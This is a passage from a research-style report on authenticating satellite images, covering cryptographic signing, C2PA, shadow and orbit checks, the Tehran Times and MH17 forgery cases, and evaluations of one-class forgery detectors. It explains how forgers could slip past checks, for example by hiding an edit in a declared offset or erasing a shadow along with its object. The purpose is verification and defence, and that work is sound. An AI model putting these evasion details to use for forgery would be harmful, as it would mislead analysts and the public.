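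For a single image, the analyst can keep the signed original untouched, work on a copy, and write down each step. If the supplier's licence lets the analyst share the original, someone who doubts the published crop can then verify the original and repeat the steps.

### Perceptual hashes and small edits

A perceptual hash is a short code computed from the general appearance of an image. It is meant to stay the same, or nearly so, when the image is reprocessed, for example by brightening or compression. The supplier signs this code, and the user accepts any image whose code is close enough to the signed one.

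It is hard to decide how close two perceptual hashes must be to count as a match. A very simple hash might divide an image of one square kilometre into 64 cells, 8 across and 8 down, and record a 1 for each cell that is brighter than the image's average and a 0 for each that is darker. Each cell would cover 15,625 square metres. The fans of one Omaha cooling tower cover about 60.5 square metres, or 0.4% of a cell. If a forger changed that whole area from pure black to pure white, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the cell's average brightness would rise by about one step. Its bit would change only if the cell had been almost exactly at the image's average, so the hash would very probably stay the same.

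With smaller cells, 10 metres wide, the code would have 10,000 bits, and erasing the tower would probably change a few of them. But orthorectifying the image with a slightly different terrain model could shift roofs and roads by several metres and change bits all over the picture. If the user tolerated 100 changed bits to allow for that, the image with the tower erased would also pass.

Researchers have designed more advanced perceptual hashes for satellite images, some using neural networks, and these may do better than this example. The Sandia paper concludes that such hashes are too flexible for strong security and relies on cryptographic hashes instead. That choice seems right for counting turbines or cooling towers, because the edits that matter are smaller than many harmless differences. A perceptual hash is more useful for finding the archived original of a recompressed picture, so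 that the analyst can compare the two directly.

### Recording the edits with C2PA

Another approach is to let the image change and keep a signed record of the changes. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes an open standard for such records. The camera or the company that creates the image signs it. Each later editor adds an entry describing the changes and signs the new version. For a data-centre image, the record might show that a satellite company issued the file, a processing firm orthorectified it and a newspaper cropped it. The reader can check that each organization signed its version and that nobody altered the file or its history afterwards.

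The C2PA standard doesn't establish that the entries are true. If the processing firm erased a tower while orthorectifying the image, entered only "orthorectified" and signed the result, every signature in the chain would be valid. A reader could discover the edit by comparing the versions from before and after processing, but the Sandia paper says that some satellite companies don't supply the earlier version. Comparing them by eye is also difficult when the image includes wavelengths that people can't see, or when legitimate processing has changed every pixel.

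A missing C2PA record means little, since a screenshot is a new file and doesn't inherit the record of the image on the screen.

### Undoing the processing to recheck the signature

The Sandia paper proposes a way for a user to check part of an image-processing firm's work without receiving the original image. The satellite computes the hash of the raw image and signs it with a private key stored on board. The firm corrects the image and tells the user exactly which operations it applied. The user reverses those operations, which should recreate the raw image bit for bit, and checks the result against the satellite's signature.

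A common correction multiplies each sensor reading by a fixed gain and adds an offset, to compensate for differences between detectors. If a detector reads 1, the gain is 10 and the offset is 5, the corrected value is 1 × 10 + 5 = 15. The user reverses this by calculating (15 − 5) ÷ 10 = 1. If the firm had changed the 15 to another value, the user would get the wrong reading back and the signature check would fail. The Sandia researchers tried this on a sample image from one of Planet's SkySat satellites, which they treated as raw although Planet had already processed it. The corrected image failed the signature check and the reversed image passed.

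A dishonest processor could hide an edit in the correction. Suppose the sensor reads 40 for a pixel on a dark fan, which normally becomes 40 × 10 + 5 = 405. The roof around it has a corrected value of 905. The processor could declare an offset of 505 for that pixel, making the fan the same colour as the roof. Reversing the operation would still give 40, and the signature check would pass. The paper proposes that the satellite's operator sign one set of gains and offsets for each sensor, which everyone would use for all its images. An offset invented for one image would not match the signed set.

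The method works only when the user can reverse the processing exactly. It therefore cannot handle orthorectification or lossy compression, which discard or blend information, and pansharpening would generally be a problem for the same reason. Most images of data centres have gone through at least one of these steps, so the method would cover only the early part of their history.

Analysts can avoid some of the problem by ordering images at an earlier stage of processing. Vantor's archive includes a "System-Ready" product for customers who want to apply their own tools. Analysts who orthorectify and sharpen the image themselves have to trust fewer of the supplier's steps. This takes more skill, though, and a residents' group would probably have to hire someone.

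### What providers offer today

The most complete public system for tracing images covers the European Union's Sentinel satellites. The Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem, the portal that distributes their data, runs a Traceability Service that keeps signed records, or "traces", of when someone created, copied or deleted an image product or declared it obsolete. A trace contains the product's hash and can identify the earlier products it was made from, which links a finished image to the raw data. Anyone can check a file against the traces without an account, but only authorised users can add traces. The traces can also include hashes for parts of a product, so someone who has only one colour band of a Sentinel-2 image may be able to check that band.

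For Ajman, a sceptic could download the Sentinel-2 product from 14 October 2024, check its hash if the service holds a trace for it, and look for the dark line of disturbed earth that the Federation of American Scientists reported. A matching hash would show that the product hadn't changed since the portal or the producer registered it. It wouldn't prove that the earlier processing was correct, because a link between two products records only that one came from the other.

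Commercial images have finer detail but usually a weaker record of their history. Planet, Vantor and Airbus do not appear to have publicly described signed deliveries or C2PA records in 2025 or 2026. They may provide signatures to particular customers, so a buyer should ask. Vantor's public descriptions cover metadata and its own control of the chain of custody. Luke Fischer, SkyFi's chief executive, told SpaceNews that customers should rely on trusted vendors because authentication is now "about verifying the pipeline". Without a signature, however, someone who receives the image third-hand has to ask the vendor or buy another copy to check it.

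Work on signing each step is at an early stage. According to datos.gob.es, the Open Geospatial Consortium, which sets standards for map data, has experimented with signatures and provenance certificates. The European Space Agency's SITH project would authenticate data at every step from its origin to the final product.

### What a signature leaves unproven

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file, but not that the signer was honest. If the Dutch company that sold the doctored image of Volkel Air Base had signed it, the signature would have been valid. The Federation of American Scientists worries that governments could ask satellite companies under their influence to alter images so subtly that nobody notices. Blurring, the usual method so far, is easy to spot, and analysts can often find a clear image on a platform in another jurisdiction. For an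 important finding, it makes sense to buy the second image from a company in a different country, even if the first is signed.

Private keys can be stolen or leaked. *Firefly* (Salkield, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Korea Meteorological Administration's website exposed the keys for one of the country's weather satellites. Those keys encrypted the data rather than signing it, but a leaked signing key would let a forger produce valid signatures. The ESA project therefore uses a scheme based on hash functions, without private keys. In a conference poster, Grzybowski proposes combining short-lived signing certificates with a public log of every processing step, so that no key stays useful for long.

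The largest gap in signing is that a signature cannot reveal changes made to an image before it was signed. In 2023 ESA invited security specialists to attack OPS-SAT, a small demonstration satellite that it operated. According to Thales (2023), a French technology company, four of its researchers got malicious code onto the satellite and could then change the camera's images and mask chosen areas before the images reached the ground. If a ground station had signed the altered images on arrival, the signatures would still have been valid.

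Attackers may also be able to interfere with the radio link. Some satellites transmit their images without any cryptographic proof of origin, so a receiver may accept a stronger false signal in place of the real one. Salkield and colleagues found that an attacker could use this weakness to add or alter fires in the data of a NASA service that maps forest fires. They list NASA's Terra and Aqua satellites as unprotected, and Landsat 7, 8 and 9 as apparently unprotected. Some newer commercial satellites authenticate their transmissions. Older ones can't be upgraded in orbit, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *SATversary* (2025) studies ways to recognise a satellite's transmitter by small peculiarities of its signal. But as *Silent Subversion* (2026) points out, checks of that kind can't detect a compromised component on the satellite, because the false data arrives from the right transmitter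 in the right format.

These attacks probably pose little risk to a residents' group in Memphis. Neither demonstration involved the high-resolution commercial satellites that analysts use to count turbines. An attacker who transmits a false signal also generally has to be near the ground station, where investigators may be able to trace the signal. It would be much easier to mislead a journalist by editing the delivered file or changing its date. The risk is more serious for governments that check each other's compliance with an agreement, since a state could have the skills and the motive.

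To make an image's history traceable, signing has to begin at the sensor. A signature added at the ground station would not reveal earlier changes made on the satellite or over the radio link. Even the satellite's main computer could sign too late, because malicious code like that on OPS-SAT might already have changed the image. The safest option is for separate hardware next to the sensor to sign the readings before other software can reach them. Each later processor then has to sign its own output. According to Salkield and colleagues, satellite builders have often omitted cryptography because fast devices that survive in space are expensive and use scarce power. American licensing rules don't fill the gap. *Appendix A to Part 960* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires applicants to confirm that they will keep control of any spacecraft with propulsion, using measures such as encryption,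 but this protects the satellite's steering, not the authenticity of its images.

### Why a missing watermark proves nothing

Companies that make image generators often mark fake images rather than real ones. Google does this with SynthID, the invisible watermark that its Google Earth tool added. When critics objected to the tool, Google replied that users could check a suspicious picture for the watermark with its Gemini app or Lens search. According to the Federation of American Scientists, researchers quickly disproved this. The Federation also objected that casual viewers were unlikely to check.

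If a reliable checker finds Google's watermark in an image, that is strong evidence that a Google model produced or altered it. If the checker finds no watermark, the image could be genuine, but it could also come from another company's model that doesn't add this watermark, or from ordinary editing software. Heavy cropping or repeated compression may also have damaged the watermark. An unaltered image with a false date would have no watermark either.

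Suppose one forgery in ten had a watermark that the checker could still read, and the checker never found one in a genuine image. If an analyst initially thought an image was equally likely to be genuine or forged, finding no watermark would lower the chance of forgery only from 50% to 47%.

Finding a watermark doesn't prove that the scene in an image is fake either. Someone might have used a Google model to sharpen a real photograph of a turbine yard. An operator who wanted to discredit such a photograph could ask the model for a trivial change and circulate the watermarked copy as proof that the turbines were AI-generated. Someone used the same trick on the photograph from Al Shifa Hospital.

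## Checking the place, the date and the geometry

Many images reach an analyst second-hand, with no signature to verify. The analyst can still compare the image with things the forger doesn't control, such as the ground around the site, the satellite's orbit and the position of the sun. These checks require free software and some trigonometry, and are worth doing before running a forensic detector, which can't identify a false caption.

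### Matching the ground

The analyst first finds the claimed site in an archive such as Google Earth and checks whether features that rarely change, like road junctions, rivers and older buildings, match those in the image. At a data centre, the surroundings are a better guide than the halls, which look nearly identical. This step alone can be enough. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* rejected a widely shared aerial picture partly because it didn't match genuine satellite images of American bases in Kuwait.

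Archive images also help check the date. Construction usually goes from bare earth to foundations to roof, so if a picture dated August shows less roof than a reference image from July, its date is probably wrong. EBU Spotlight's *Advanced geospatial intelligence (GEOINT) with satellite imagery*, a tutorial for journalists, recommends the historical slider in Google Earth Pro for such comparisons. It also recommends recording the coordinates, capture date and provider of every image, and computing a SHA-256 hash of the finished comparison to show later that it hasn't changed.

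### Checking the orbit

If the caption names a satellite and a time, the analyst can check whether that satellite was in a position to take the picture. Satellite trackers publish orbital data, which free software can use to calculate where the satellite was at that time and how high it was above the site's horizon. The caption is wrong if the satellite was on the far side of the Earth or too low in the sky to take a usable picture.

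A suitable pass proves much less, because the satellite may not have captured a usable image. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service, which looked for satellite images of the attack on Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, says that a satellite records only 10% to 30% of the time to save energy, and that clouds may block its view. A matching entry in the provider's catalogue is better evidence that an image exists. The prosecutors also say that many satellites follow similar orbits and photograph the same places at about the same time of day. A forger who changes only the date may therefore be able to choose a day when a real satellite passed at the right hour.

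### Measuring shadows

The sun's height above the horizon depends on the latitude, the date and the time of day:

sin(sun's elevation) = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle)

shadow length on level ground = height of object ÷ tan(sun's elevation)

Declination is the sun's angle north or south of the equator. It is 23.4° on 21 June and about −10° on 19 October. The hour angle is 15° for every hour before or after solar noon, when the sun is highest, so it is 22.5° at 10:30 solar time.

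Suppose a turbine at Colossus, in Memphis (35° north), has an exhaust stack 10 metres high. At 10:30 on 19 October, the first formula gives 0.574 × (−0.174) + 0.819 × 0.985 × 0.924 = 0.646, so the sun is 40.2° above the horizon. The shadow is 10 ÷ 0.845 = 11.8 metres long, or 39 pixels at a resolution of 30 centimetres. At the same hour on 21 June, the sun is 67.3° above the horizon and the shadow is 4.2 metres long, or 14 pixels.

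| Date, 10:30 solar time | Sun's elevation | Shadow of a 10 m stack | Pixels at 30 cm | Direction of shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June | 67.3° | 4.2 m | 14 | 65° west of north |
| 19 October | 40.2° | 11.8 m | 39 | 30° west of north |
| 26 October | 37.8° | 12.9 m | 43 | 28° west of north |
| 21 December | 27.8° | 19.0 m | 63 | 23° west of north |

If a forger pasted a turbine from a June image into the October image of Colossus, its shadow would be about a third as long as its neighbours' shadows and would point 35° away from theirs. An analyst could see both differences without knowing the height of the stacks, if the turbines were the same type.

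Checking the date of a whole image is harder. The analyst needs an object of known height, or the same object in a reference image whose date is certain. In October, a week's difference changes the shadow's length by about four pixels, which is measurable if its edge is sharp, but in late June the change is less than a pixel. The analyst also has to use the correct solar time. On 19 October, clocks in Memphis show about 11:15 at 10:30 solar time, because of summer time and the sun's slightly uneven pace through the year. If the analyst used 9:30 by mistake, the predicted shadow would be 52 pixels long, and a genuine image would look badly misdated. Where turbines stand close together, a shadow that falls on the next unit also looks shorter than one on level ground.

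### Measuring lean

Unless the satellite is directly overhead, a tall object appears to lean away from it. On the map, the object's top is displaced from its base by the object's height divided by the tangent of the satellite's elevation angle. With the satellite at 60°, the top of a 10-metre stack is displaced by 5.8 metres, or 19 pixels at 30 centimetres per pixel. At 80°, it is displaced by 1.8 metres, or six pixels. Ordinary orthorectification doesn't remove the lean, because the terrain model usually describes the ground without the buildings on it.

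All the stacks in one capture should lean in the same direction, and by an amount that fits the viewing angle in the provider's metadata. If one turbine's stack leans east while the others lean west, it came from another capture. It may have been pasted in, but a mosaic also combines captures, so the analyst should first check whether a seam runs between the turbines.

### Repeated detail and the *Tehran Times* image

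Next the analyst looks for details that repeat where they shouldn't. DW describes a fake image of Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery in which every plume of smoke was at nearly the same stage, because the forger had copied one plume several times. Data centres normally have rows of identical chillers, so there the analyst looks for repeated irregular marks, such as puddles, tyre tracks or the same oil stain beside two turbines.

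The same details can also appear in two images supposedly taken on different dates. In the first days of the 2026 war with Iran, the *Tehran Times*, a state-aligned English-language newspaper, posted two satellite images on X that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian strike destroyed it. According to DW, the post had more than 950,000 views.

Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, identified the site as the American naval base in Manama, Bahrain. Social media posts had wrongly named it as the Al Udeid base, which is in a different country. DW matched the "before" image to a Google Earth capture of the Manama base from 10 February 2025, in which every vehicle was in the same position.

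The "after" image was an altered version of the same capture. Chopra (2026), in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, reports that a row of cars stood in identical positions in the authentic image and the altered one. If the altered image were real, the cars would have had to stay in place for more than a year and through the attack. The generative model had also changed the shapes of buildings, and Summers found extra structures at the top and bottom of the frame. The strike couldn't explain these changes. Google's SynthID watermark confirmed that a Google model had made at least part of the image.

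Reuters and the *New York Times* published genuine images of the base, which also showed damage to the white dome seen in the fake, but such images were scarce at the time. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site citing *The Economist*, reports that Planet had imposed a two-week blackout on its high-resolution images of the region. An old archive image may still be enough to find the source of a fake of an existing site, as it was here.

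Parked cars could be just as useful at a data centre, because builders come and go every day. Vehicles in identical positions are weaker evidence in a storage yard, where they may stand still for months.

### A second image and the MH17 dispute

The last check is to find an image from another provider taken at nearly the same time. A forger who has altered one company's picture usually can't alter the other company's archive. The best-documented example concerns Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a Buk surface-to-air missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014.

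Four days later, Russia's defence ministry published six satellite pictures to suggest that Ukraine was responsible. One, dated 17 July, showed a Ukrainian base north of Donetsk with a Buk launcher missing from its usual place. Another, also dated 17 July, showed two launchers in a field near the village of Zaroshchenske.

Bellingcat's *Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images Released by the Russian Ministry of Defense* (2015) compared the pictures of the base with dated images in Google Earth. Those images showed no visible pool beside a leaking parked vehicle on 30 May and a large one on 19 June. The ministry's picture dated 14 July showed a small pool, and the one dated 17 July showed a somewhat larger one. Both pictures therefore seemed to be from the first half of June or shortly after. Marks in the soil supported this, since vegetation had covered them by 19 June.

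Bellingcat then raised money to buy an image of the base that the American company DigitalGlobe had taken at 11:08 local time on 17 July. The ministry hadn't said which time zone it used, but Bellingcat's *Comparison of Digital Globe 17 July Satellite Imagery* (2015) calculated that the two images were at most 36 minutes apart. The launcher was still there in the purchased image, though that alone wouldn't have been conclusive, because a launcher can drive away in half an hour. But the ministry's picture also showed large patches of worn grass that closely matched the image from 30 May and were absent on 2, 17 and 21 July.

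A participant in *Bellingcat Analysis of Satellite Imagery Used In Russian Claims Against Ukraine*, a thread on the forum Metabunk, objected that Google Earth isn't a reliable source of dates. Another replied that Bellingcat had checked the dates against DigitalGlobe's catalogue. The objection is reasonable for mosaics, but the purchased image had its own catalogue number and time. Bellingcat also ruled out an honest mistake on the grounds that the ministry had insisted the dates were accurate. That argument is weaker, because officials can repeat a mistake without knowing it.

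### Error level analysis

Bellingcat's first report also used error level analysis, which drew most of the criticism. A JPEG loses some detail each time it is saved. Error level analysis saves the image again at a known quality and measures how much each area changes. An area pasted in later may have been compressed fewer times, so it may change by a different amount.

However, the amount of change also depends on what the area shows. Even in an unaltered picture, smooth surfaces change little and sharp edges change more. The ministry's files were small, heavily compressed presentation slides with labels on them. Bellingcat still concluded that someone had very probably added clouds to the picture of the base and altered the vehicles in the picture of the field. It also pointed to metadata showing that the files had passed through Adobe Photoshop, though someone may have used it only to add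 the labels.

Neal Krawetz founded FotoForensics, the online tool that Bellingcat had used. He argued that error level analysis could not show whether the picture of the base was real or fake, only that the picture was of low quality and that someone had added the labels last. Jens Kriese, a German image analyst, told *Der Spiegel* that the method was subjective and compared Bellingcat's use of it to reading tea leaves. Both were objecting to the error level analysis, and their criticism doesn't explain the grass or the pool.

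In 2016 Dill, Lewis and colleagues at the Middlebury Institute, an American graduate school, re-examined two of the slides with Tungstène, a professional forensic suite (Dill, Lewis and colleagues, 2016). They used separate filters for compression, noise and duplicated pixels, and several marked the same regions of the base picture that Bellingcat had. The researchers concluded that someone had "almost certainly" altered or added the cloud on the left, and had more than likely altered the one on the right.

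Dill and colleagues were less certain about what had happened to the launchers in the field. The noise around the launchers resembled that of the labels, and the launchers were sharper than the ground. Yet the same launchers looked unaltered in the enlarged boxes on the slide. They thought that someone might have pasted the launchers in or only sharpened them. The ministry had said that it blurred the field to hide the satellite's resolution, which might account for some of the difference in sharpness. Roger Cozien, who designed Tungstène, warned against treating anomalies as proof of deliberate falsification, according to Consortium News' *MH-17* (2016), an article hostile to the researchers' findings. Krawetz called the researchers' report "outright fraud" on Twitter, according to Parry, a journalist who disputed the case against Russia.

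The re-examination gives some support to Bellingcat's suspicion about the clouds, but it doesn't make error level analysis reliable. The dating of the base pictures never depended on that method. An analyst with a suspicious JPEG of a turbine yard would do better to look for a second image than to run error level analysis on the first.

### The geometry of the field picture

The picture of the two launchers mattered most to Russia's accusation, and it was harder to check. The image Bellingcat bought covered the base but not the field. Bellingcat used changes in the soil to date the field picture to before 15 July, but this evidence was less clear than the evidence from the leaking vehicle.

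Marco Langbroek, a Dutch satellite tracker who advised the country's parliament on the case, checked the orbit and viewing angle instead. His *MH17* (2016) found that a Russian satellite, Resurs-P1, had passed at the right time, if the stated time of 11:32 was 08:32 Universal Time. At its highest, the satellite was 57.5° above the horizon, to the west of the field. The picture should therefore have shown the western sides of the launchers, but it showed them from almost directly above. Others suggested that the satellite might have taken the picture earlier in its pass, so he also modelled the view with the satellite at 45.1°, and found no match.

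Langbroek also thought the shadows pointed slightly the wrong way. His figure for the sun's elevation, 60.6°, is within about a tenth of a degree of the result from the formula used above for Memphis. The weak point in his analysis is that the launchers are small. He gives a Buk's height as 3.8 metres, so at 57.5° it should lean by 2.4 metres, which is only two or three pixels at 1-metre resolution. He warned that he was not a professional photo interpreter and that unknown processing might have affected the picture.

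The orbit check was more conclusive about Russia's claim that images published by Ukraine came from an American Key Hole spy satellite. Langbroek found that the images' times didn't match the passes of those satellites but did match those of three DigitalGlobe commercial satellites.

The original files could have resolved most of these questions. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service asked Russia for them and received low-resolution copies. In March 2020 Russian officials replied that they had not kept the imagery of the field. Langbroek added a note to his article that June saying that prosecutors at the MH17 trial had rejected the imagery with the help of a European Space Agency analysis.

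### Edits that pass these checks

If a forger erases both an object and its shadow, there is no shadow or lean left to measure. Flat objects, such as concrete pads, are the easiest to erase because they cast almost no shadow. Erasing the stack at Colossus from the October image would mean filling in both the stack and its 39-pixel shadow. Generative tools make that much less work than it used to be, and the edited image would still have the right location, satellite and time.

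Copying within one image is harder to detect. If a forger duplicated four turbines in the October image of Colossus to fake a permit violation, the copies would have the correct shadows and lean because they came from the same capture. The analyst would have to notice repeated stains or find another image of the site to compare.

Content from a different image passes the shadow check if the sun was in the same position, which happens twice a year. At the same solar time, shadows in Memphis are practically the same on 22 February and 19 October. At Ajman, someone could relabel the image of 22 August, which shows steel frames, as one from 21 April, the day of Khazna's announcement. The shadows would fit the false date almost perfectly. The sun's declination differs by only about 0.3° between the two days, which would change the shadow of a 10-metre column by a few centimetres. The image from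 3 April, which shows unfinished foundations, would be much better evidence against the false date.

Forgers can also get the geometry right deliberately. *Deepfake Geospatial Information* (Glaser, 2023) presents work by researchers in Princeton and Berlin who built synthetic satellite images of nuclear power plants with a game engine, which lets the user choose the time of day, cloud cover and viewing angle. Google's short-lived image tool required less skill because it started from a real view. IBTimes UK's *Google Earth AI Images Let Users Fake Events on Real Satellite Maps* said that the fabricated details appeared at true coordinates with the right light and angle. That claim wasn't based on measurements, and a model can still get shadows wrong, but an analyst shouldn't expect such fakes to fail a geometry check.

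### How well people spot fakes

This report has no controlled study to cite on how well trained analysts, or anyone else, can spot fake satellite images. Symeon Papadopoulos, who researches media verification at the Greek institute CERTH, told DW that most people are very unfamiliar with satellite images. His opinion is that if a forger changes a small detail, "most likely nobody will notice". The number of views on the *Tehran Times* post doesn't show how many viewers believed the image.

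The successful investigations don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many fakes went unnoticed. An analyst who finds nothing wrong with a picture of a data centre therefore can't give a tested probability that this judgement is right. To measure the error rate, researchers would have to show people a mix of unaltered images and altered ones, such as images with a single cooling tower removed, and count both the false alarms and the misses.

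## Detectors trained only on unaltered images

Detection software is easier to test than people because researchers can run it on hundreds of forgeries and count how many it misses. But training it on forgeries means guessing what forgers will do, and new software keeps adding methods that older training sets don't contain. According to *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (2020), a survey of the field, collecting examples of every possible manipulation can be prohibitively difficult.

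One-class detectors learn only from unaltered images, which satellite agencies and companies supply in large numbers, so they don't need examples of forgeries. This probably makes them somewhat less accurate. Mas Montserrat, Horváth and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Autoregressive Ensembles for Satellite Imagery Manipulation Detection*, acknowledge that supervised detectors tend to perform better. One-class detectors flag whatever looks unusual, so they can miss a forgery that resembles ordinary satellite imagery and raise a false alarm over a genuine object that never appeared in the training images.

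### How the 2018 detector works

*Satellite Image Forgery Detection and Localization Using GAN and One-Class Classifier* (Yarlagadda, Güera and colleagues, 2018) describes an early detector of this kind, built at Purdue University and the Polytechnic University of Milan. The detector first cuts a colour image into patches of 64 by 64 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each patch contains 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers.

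An autoencoder, a neural network in two halves, then compresses each patch. The encoder reduces the patch's 12,288 numbers to 2,048, called a feature vector, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the patch from them. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixel values. Because the feature vector has only a sixth as many numbers as the patch, the network has to rely on regularities in the training patches, such as the way neighbouring pixels vary together. The researchers trained it only on unaltered patches, so it learns the regularities of unaltered images.

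The researchers then trained the autoencoder further with a second network, the discriminator. They trained the discriminator to distinguish real patches from rebuilt ones, and the autoencoder to rebuild patches that the discriminator would classify as real. Two networks trained against each other in this way form a generative adversarial network, or GAN. After training, the researchers needed only the encoder.

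Next, a one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the feature vectors of the unaltered patches. It measures how similar two vectors are with this formula:

similarity = exp(−squared distance ÷ 2,048)

Each vector has 2,048 entries, so the division gives the average squared difference per entry. Identical vectors have a similarity of 1. If every entry differs by 1, the similarity is 0.37, and if every entry differs by 2, it is 0.02. The machine multiplies a new vector's similarities to selected training vectors by learned weights, adds up the results and subtracts a threshold. A low result means the patch resembles little in the training set.

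Finally, the software places each patch's result at the patch's original position to form a map of anomalies. It locates a forgery by marking the areas with values below a chosen threshold, and uses the lowest value on the map to decide whether the image as a whole is forged.

Judging an image by its strangest patch produces more false alarms on large images, because they contain more patches. The training images were 650 pixels square and yielded 361 overlapping patches each. An image of one square kilometre at 30-centimetre resolution would yield about 10,600 at the same spacing. If one genuine patch in 10,000 crossed the threshold, independently of the others, the detector would wrongly flag about 4% of the small images and 65% of the large ones. Overlapping patches aren't independent, so the real increase would be smaller, but an analyst would still do well to crop the image to the equipment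 in question. Processing the whole square kilometre would take only about five seconds at the speed of the researchers' workstation, which took half a millisecond per patch.

### The test on Landsat images

Yarlagadda and colleagues used 130 colour images from one satellite in the American Landsat programme. They extracted 10,830 patches from 30 of the images and used 80% of the patches for training and 20% to choose between network designs. They left another 50 images unaltered. They pasted objects such as aeroplanes and clouds onto the remaining 50, at random positions and in three sizes, which gave 150 forgeries.

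| Width of pasted object | Detection AUC | Localisation AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 0.797 | 0.902 |
| 64 pixels | 0.920 | 0.961 |
| 128 pixels | 0.972 | 0.974 |

The detector rated a forged image as more suspicious than a genuine one about four times in five when the forged objects were smallest. An object 32 pixels wide fills at most a quarter of a patch, so most of what the encoder receives is genuine. The largest objects can cover whole patches.

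The adversarial training made little difference. It raised the detection scores by 0.013 to 0.022, which the researchers took as a reason to use it, but slightly lowered the localisation scores for small and medium objects. The test used 50 forged images and 50 genuine ones, too few to show whether such small differences are real. The standard error of the 0.797 score, calculated with a standard formula, is about 0.045.

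The localisation scores are less impressive than they look, because nearly all the pixels in each image are genuine. A 32-pixel object covers at most 1,024 of the image's 422,500 pixels. If a detector marked 90% of the forged pixels and only 5% of the genuine ones, it would mark about 920 forged pixels and 21,000 genuine ones. An analyst looking for an altered turbine would then have to search a marked area that was about 96% false alarms.

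### Later detectors and small forgeries

Horváth, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2020) set a harder test in *Manipulation Detection in Satellite Images Using Deep Belief Networks*. They collected 293 Sentinel images of Slovenia, each 1,000 pixels square, and trained their detector on 98 of them. They tested it on 95 other unaltered images and on 500 forgeries, which they made by pasting 19 objects, including clouds, planes, smoke and drones, into 100 images. The objects were 16 to 256 pixels wide.

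Their detector is a deep belief network, which models the probabilities of its inputs in two stacked layers. Like an autoencoder, it compresses a 64-pixel patch and rebuilds it. The researchers used the rebuilding error as the anomaly score, assuming that a network trained on unaltered patches would rebuild forged ones badly. To judge a whole image, they calculated how far the anomaly map's highest value was above its average, relative to how much the map varied.

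They also ran the 2018 detector on the new images, along with Sat-SVDD, a 2019 method from the same group. Sat-SVDD trains its encoder to pack the feature vectors of unaltered patches into a sphere and flags any patch whose vector falls outside it. The table gives detection scores (AUC).

| Width of pasted object | 2018 detector, Landsat | 2018 detector, Sentinel | Sat-SVDD, Sentinel | Deep belief network, Sentinel |
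|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | not tested | 0.507 | 0.453 | 0.582 |
| 32 pixels | 0.797 | 0.596 | 0.577 | 0.685 |
| 64 pixels | 0.920 | 0.759 | 0.800 | 0.826 |
| 128 pixels | 0.972 | 0.815 | 0.874 | 0.883 |
| 256 pixels | not tested | 0.838 | 0.899 | 0.896 |

The 2018 detector did much worse on the Sentinel images than on the Landsat ones. The satellite, the scenery, the pasted objects and the image size had all changed, so the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the drop. Still, a detector's score on one test set doesn't reliably predict its score on another. Horváth and colleagues say that their own network correctly detects small forgeries. That overstates its performance on objects 16 pixels wide, where its score of 0.582 is only slightly better than guessing.

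The researchers scored localisation by the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. This replaced the measure that had made the 2018 detector look better than it was. On the new measure, random guessing scores only the share of pixels that the forger changed, which is at most 0.1% for a 32-pixel object in these images.

Mas Montserrat and colleagues, from the same group at Purdue, used this measure and the same forgeries to test a detector that works pixel by pixel. It uses PixelCNN and its variant Gated PixelCNN, neural networks that other researchers had designed to generate images. The network goes through the image in a fixed order and, for each colour value, uses the earlier pixels to assign a probability to each of the 256 possibilities. The detector then measures how surprising the actual value is. A value with a probability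 of one in four carries 2 bits of surprise, and one with a probability of one in a thousand carries about 10. The detector classifies pixels above a chosen level of surprise as forged.

A single network scanning the image in one direction might produce high surprise values at the near edge of a pasted object but lower ones inside it, once the network had adapted. The researchers therefore combined 50 versions of the network, saved at different points in training, and randomly assigned each version one of eight scanning orders. They averaged the versions' probabilities before calculating the surprise.

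| Width of pasted object | Random guessing (at most) | 2018 detector | Sat-SVDD | Deep belief network | Gated PixelCNN ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 0.0003 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.463 |
| 32 pixels | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.133 | 0.538 |
| 64 pixels | 0.004 | 0.025 | 0.181 | 0.317 | 0.611 |
| 128 pixels | 0.016 | 0.183 | 0.344 | 0.405 | 0.656 |
| 256 pixels | 0.066 | 0.378 | 0.557 | 0.488 | 0.728 |

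The ensemble did far better than the others on small objects, where the 2018 detector had almost no success. Mas Montserrat and colleagues attribute the 2018 detector's poor results to its use of patches. An object 16 pixels wide fills at most a sixteenth of a 64-pixel patch, and a detector that gives the whole patch one score can't show which part of it was altered.

All 500 images in the ensemble's test contained a forgery. The test therefore measured how well the ensemble finds the forged part of an image already known to be forged, but not how often it would mark part of an unaltered image as forged. An analyst with a suspicious picture of a turbine yard would need to know both.

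*Manipulation Detection in Satellite Images Using Vision Transformer* (2021) returned to rebuilding the image, using a type of network that compares all the patches with one another. Abady and colleagues explain that the method subtracts the rebuilt image from the original, both before and after applying an edge-sharpening filter. It then averages the two differences, marks the pixels above a threshold and removes stray specks. One of its tests is closer to data-centre imagery than anything in the tables above. The researchers pasted objects from images taken by Planet's PlanetScope satellites into images from WorldView-3, whose sharpest products have pixels about 30 centimetres wide.

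The F1 score was about 0.36. If the detector marked as many pixels as the forger had changed, roughly one marked pixel in three would be right. This score can't be compared directly with those in the tables above, which use other measures.

### Recognising which satellite took the picture

Another approach is to look for signs that part of an image came from a different satellite. Training requires only unaltered images labelled with the satellite that took them.

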